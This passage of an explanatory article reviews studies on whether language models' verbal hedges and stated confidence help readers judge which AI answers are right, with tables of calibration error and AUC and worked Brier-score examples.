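Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 native English speakers in the United States to judge from an AI's explanations how likely its answers were to be right. Each participant rated 40 answers in one of two main experiments. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as high school physics, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

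The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

They then compared the two kinds of confidence on two measures. The first, expected calibration error, groups judgments by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If people are 80% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the gap is 0.20. The second, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

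Both measures are necessary. Someone who gave every claim in the example above an 81% chance of being true would have a calibration error of zero but couldn't tell which claims were wrong.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
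| AUC: model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

When people read the models' usual explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished them fairly well. People also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better calibrated on it than the others.

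The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, whereas GPT-4o got 85% on the larger pool of 5,000 trivia questions. A participant who expected an AI's ordinary level of accuracy would have been too trusting on the selected questions. The selection is less of a problem for the AUC results, since AUC doesn't depend on how many answers are right overall.

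In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in three lengths: a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or just the opening phrase and the answer. For all three models, surer wording strongly raised people's confidence. Long explanations also raised confidence, but they made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (average AUC 0.54) than the opening phrase and answer alone (0.57).

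Both averages are below the 0.59 to 0.60 that people achieved with the models' usual explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence. Participants took "I am not sure" seriously even when it had nothing to do with the answer's reliability, which made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. This compares different groups of people, but we would expect it from the last column of the first table.

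To find out what would happen if the wording were informative, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only those of the same ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "I am not sure" ratings where the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "I am sure" ratings where it was above 75%. As the matched rows of the table show, people's calibration error fell for all three models, and their AUC rose by 0.05 to 0.11.

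The gain comes from a simulation, and nobody used a chatbot with matched wording. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these data, which makes the gain look somewhat larger. When they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still better than 0.589. A real chatbot with matched wording might do better than the simulation, because regular users could learn that its hedges are informative.

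Telling a model to sound unsure can also change its reasoning. In one short explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that it wasn't sure the answer was A, gave a muddled reason, and ended by giving D as the correct answer. Readers may have doubted such an answer because it contradicted itself rather than because of the hedge. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less sure. The gains were similar, so such contradictions probably don't account for most of them.

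### Better beliefs without better answers

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers after reading the AI's. Matched wording did not make these answers more accurate, even though it helped people recognise which of the AI's answers were doubtful.

Participants had little basis for replacing a doubtful answer. They chose the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer has only a 40% chance of being right helps someone who can look up the correct one, but not someone who would otherwise guess among the other three options. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants could use any resource, and first-person hedges raised their accuracy. A hedge would also help someone asking about leftover rice, because she can search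 for a storage time or throw the rice away.

The finding that people overestimate AI answers also suggests an exception to the rule that hedges must be informative to help. Suppose hedges carry no information, 81% of claims are true, and a reader believes all of them at 95%. Her Brier score is about 0.174. If meaningless hedges lower her belief in 30% of the claims to 80%, it improves to 0.168. She still can't tell which claims are wrong, but she was too trusting, so a warning that made her slightly less trusting would have helped wherever it appeared. A fall in overreliance therefore doesn't by itself show that the hedges were in the right places.

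### Whether hedges mark the wrong claims

The most important question for a reader is whether a chatbot's hedged claims are wrong more often than its other claims. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested this on three sets of short factual questions. They trained a small program to score how confident an answer sounds, using people's ratings of similar sentences. They then calculated how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows this measure, the AUC, for three models, first when they simply answered and then when they were told to hedge if unsure.

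| Model and instruction | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no instruction | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to hedge | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no instruction | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b, told to hedge | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B, no instruction | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B, told to hedge | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The instruction improved every figure. Without it, the wording was often close to useless. The exception, GPT-5 mini's 0.76 on the very hard SimpleQA questions, may be due more to refusals than to hedges, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence.

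The invented example of 100 claims shows what these figures would mean for a reader. There, a right claim is more likely to be plain than a wrong one is, and the AUC works out at about 0.70. That is close to the better results in the table for models told to hedge. Now suppose the chatbot still hedges 30 claims, but 58 of the 70 plain claims are true and 23 of the 30 hedged ones are. The AUC is then 0.54, the same as for GPT-5 mini on NQ-Open without the instruction. Hedged claims are still slightly less reliable (77% against 83%), but a reader who believes plain claims at 90% and hedged ones at 60% scores

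*(58 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 23 × 0.16 + 7 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.165*

She would have scored 0.154 by ignoring the hedges, and only slightly better, 0.153, with a perfectly judged discount of six points. When hedges are this weak, ignoring them barely reduces readers' accuracy, and taking "probably" literally reduces it more.

The hedges conveyed less information than the models could have given. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini for a numerical confidence score, its AUC on NQ-Open was 0.74, compared with 0.60 for the hedges it wrote when instructed to. The scoring program may also make hedges look clearer than they are to readers. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences for the program's test set but kept only 12,762, discarding those far from the average, so the test set understates how much ordinary readers disagree about what a hedge means.

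Better wording can help only so much, because a model's confidence only partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls this the discriminative gap. It cites an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task for one good method of measuring confidence. It also describes a realistic case in which a model's confidence is well calibrated but 25% of its answers are wrong. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold more than half of the correct ones.

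If the model withheld its doubtful claims, it would answer fewer than 40 of 100 questions. This is a good argument for hedging those claims instead of deleting them, since a hedged claim can still be useful. Many hedged claims will also be true, so readers who treat "probably" as a sign that a claim is wrong would throw away the same correct answers that the model would have withheld.

### Whether hedges show how confident the model is

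A hedge can also reflect the model's confidence, accurately or not, which is separate from whether the claim is true. Suppose a chatbot gives the four-day limit every time anyone asks, and four days is wrong. An unhedged sentence would accurately convey the chatbot's confidence but mislead the reader. Another chatbot might hedge everything it writes about food safety, however confident it is. The hedges would convey its confidence badly but still help readers if it made more mistakes about food than about other subjects.

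Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether wording reflects confidence in 16 models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 14 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 families. They measured confidence by asking a model the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers supported a claim. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how decisive the wording was. For a single answer, the score is

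*faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence*

The researchers averaged how well a model's wording fit its confidence, giving low and high levels of confidence equal weight. A model that never hedges would score about 0.5, because its wording fits perfectly when it is fully confident and not at all when it has no confidence.

Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many hardly hedged, even on claims they contradicted when asked again. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, with Gemini 2.0 Flash rising from 0.41 to 0.61 and GPT-4o mini from 0.45 to 0.52. These higher averages are on the high side because they use whichever instruction worked best for each set of questions.

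Liu and colleagues got further improvements by telling models to reflect on their own confidence before answering. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a simpler instruction in 83% of comparisons. The study did not test what people believed after reading, so it does not show whether they learned more from the answers they preferred.

The study also found that matching a model's wording to its confidence is largely a separate problem from matching its confidence to the facts. For nine of the 16 models, faithfulness correlated only weakly with calibration error (below 0.25 in either direction). Two methods designed to make confidence match the facts made faithfulness much worse. With GPT-4o mini on one set of questions, they lowered it from 0.57 to 0.21 and 0.13.

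A model's hedges might not match its confidence by human standards but still follow a consistent pattern that regular users could learn. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), Liu and Cohan looked for such patterns in 13 models: three versions each of GPT-5 and Gemini (up to Gemini 3.1 Pro), five sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama models. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, again by comparing repeated answers.

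The dictionaries were tolerably accurate within one kind of task and less accurate across tasks. For GPT-5, the average confidence associated with a hedge differed from the model's actual confidence by about 11 percentage points on new questions of the same kind, and by 26 points on questions of a different kind. A user who learned what "probably" meant from trivia answers could be badly misled by it in a medical answer. In the trivia games run by Zhou and colleagues, misleading wording did lasting harm to players' decisions.

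Different hedges also tended to express nearly the same confidence. In answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation between hedges was only about 8% of their average confidence. If that average was 80%, most hedges would have been within six or seven points of it. Readers who distinguish "likely" from "possibly" may therefore be inferring a difference in confidence that isn't there.

Whether a sentence was hedged at all was a more dependable sign of confidence. Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one task to another, partly because a plain sentence usually meant higher confidence than a hedged one. When Liu and Cohan left out plain sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The reader of the rice answer can still discount two sentences out of ten, because she needs to know only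 which two are hedged, not whether "probably" is stronger than "seems".

Wrong answers also tended to contain hedges associated with lower confidence. But the models in this study gave brief answers and were instructed to hedge only when uncertain, at most once per sentence. Liu and Cohan did not test long answers, where a model has many more sentences to hedge in.

### Putting a known probability into words

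Choosing a suitable word is hard even when the probability is known. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this step separately by giving nine models the numbers. Each model saw 100 simulated predictions of an event, such as a flood, a cancer diagnosis or a good view of the northern lights. It then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 mini, and seven smaller open models from the DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Gemma families.

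The models mostly produced the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but the phrases did not reliably vary with the size of the numbers. The models were considerably worse at describing how certain a prediction was than at describing how likely the event was. The same probability could also get a different phrase when the subject changed.

This result does not cover the models' own confidence or the correctness of their answers. The certainty task was also hard, because the most similar predictions differed in spread by only about 6%, while an estimate of spread from 100 numbers is typically off by about 7%. Even a statistician could have put some of them in the wrong order. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the relevant figures stated, and the models still chose poorly. However, the scoring also penalised models that left some of the phrases unused. All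 the simulated predictions were fairly precise, so a model that called every one "highly certain" would have scored badly for a defensible choice.

### Long answers written to help readers forecast

The studies so far used single answers or had models choose a phrase. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses whole paragraphs. It defines a model as well calibrated if people who read its text can then make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions.

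They trained Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, in two stages. First, it wrote eight paragraphs on the same topic, and Claude 2 summarised them into one, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. The model learned to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, a program standing in for a reader took each new paragraph and gave a probability for every possible answer to a trivia question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that this simulated reader gave to the correct answer:

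*reward = log(probability given to the correct answer)*

A paragraph scores −0.36 if it leads the reader to put 70% on the truth, and −2.30 if it leads her to put 10% on it. Confident errors therefore lower the score sharply, and the model often does best by spreading probability over several plausible answers. In a paragraph about a classic novel, for example, the trained model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance and divided the rest among other books.

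Band and colleagues compared this model with one they had trained only to get facts right, which stated its claims plainly. Human readers judged both models' paragraphs for 1,008 trivia questions. In all the other tests, Claude simulated the reader.

| Test | Reader | Calibration error, plain text | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Human | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Trivia | Simulated | 0.367 | 0.108 |
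| Science exam questions | Simulated | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | Simulated | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | Simulated | 0.601 | 0.266 |

The human result comes from people who were not ordinary readers, which weakens it as evidence that expressing doubt in long answers makes readers more accurate. Of 117 online workers who took a first test, 32 passed. The researchers hired the best 15 of those after a second test that took about an hour, and later dropped five whose judgments had stopped agreeing with Claude's. They told the workers to ignore what they already knew and to interpret the paragraphs literally. The workers also saw the correct answer, because part of their job was to mark whether the paragraph's main answer was right.

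So the workers were reporting how much confidence a paragraph expressed, not necessarily how much they believed it. This makes the plain text look particularly bad. Someone who reads a plain paragraph literally will give its answer 100%, so her calibration error is the share of answers that are wrong. The plain model got 59.6% of the questions right and 40.4% wrong, which gives a calibration error of 0.404. Real readers are less credulous than this, and participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had calibration errors of 0.165 to 0.291 even with the models' usual explanations. The benefit for such people would probably be smaller.

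The trained model also expressed much of its doubt in percentages. A literal reader can copy "75%" into her forecast, but she has to interpret "probably". For hedges in words, the biography test used a fixed list that set "likely" and "probable" at 75% and "possible" at 30%, which Claude could extend to other phrases. Human readers would vary much more in how they interpret such phrases.

The pattern across subjects depends less on who was reading. The model was trained on trivia questions, and its calibration error roughly doubled on science questions and tripled on biomedical ones. A reader who had found its percentages reliable on trivia would trust them too much on health questions.

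The paragraphs also hedged far more than the rice answer does. In one about tanagers, the model hedged its claims about their diet, habitat, song and plumage, and even wrote "I believe" before saying that a tanager is a bird. A paid worker looking for a percentage can find the right one, but someone skimming may stop noticing the hedges.

No later study seems to have repeated the human test with ordinary readers and worded hedges. Such a study would need three versions of the same long answers: one without hedges, one with hedges on the claims the model is least sure of, and one with the same number of hedges in randomly chosen sentences. Readers would estimate the probability that each of several claims in each version is true, and the researchers would compare their Brier scores. If both hedged versions improved the scores equally, readers would have gained only from being less trusting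 in general. If hedges on doubtful claims improved the scores more than random ones, readers would have used them to find the errors.
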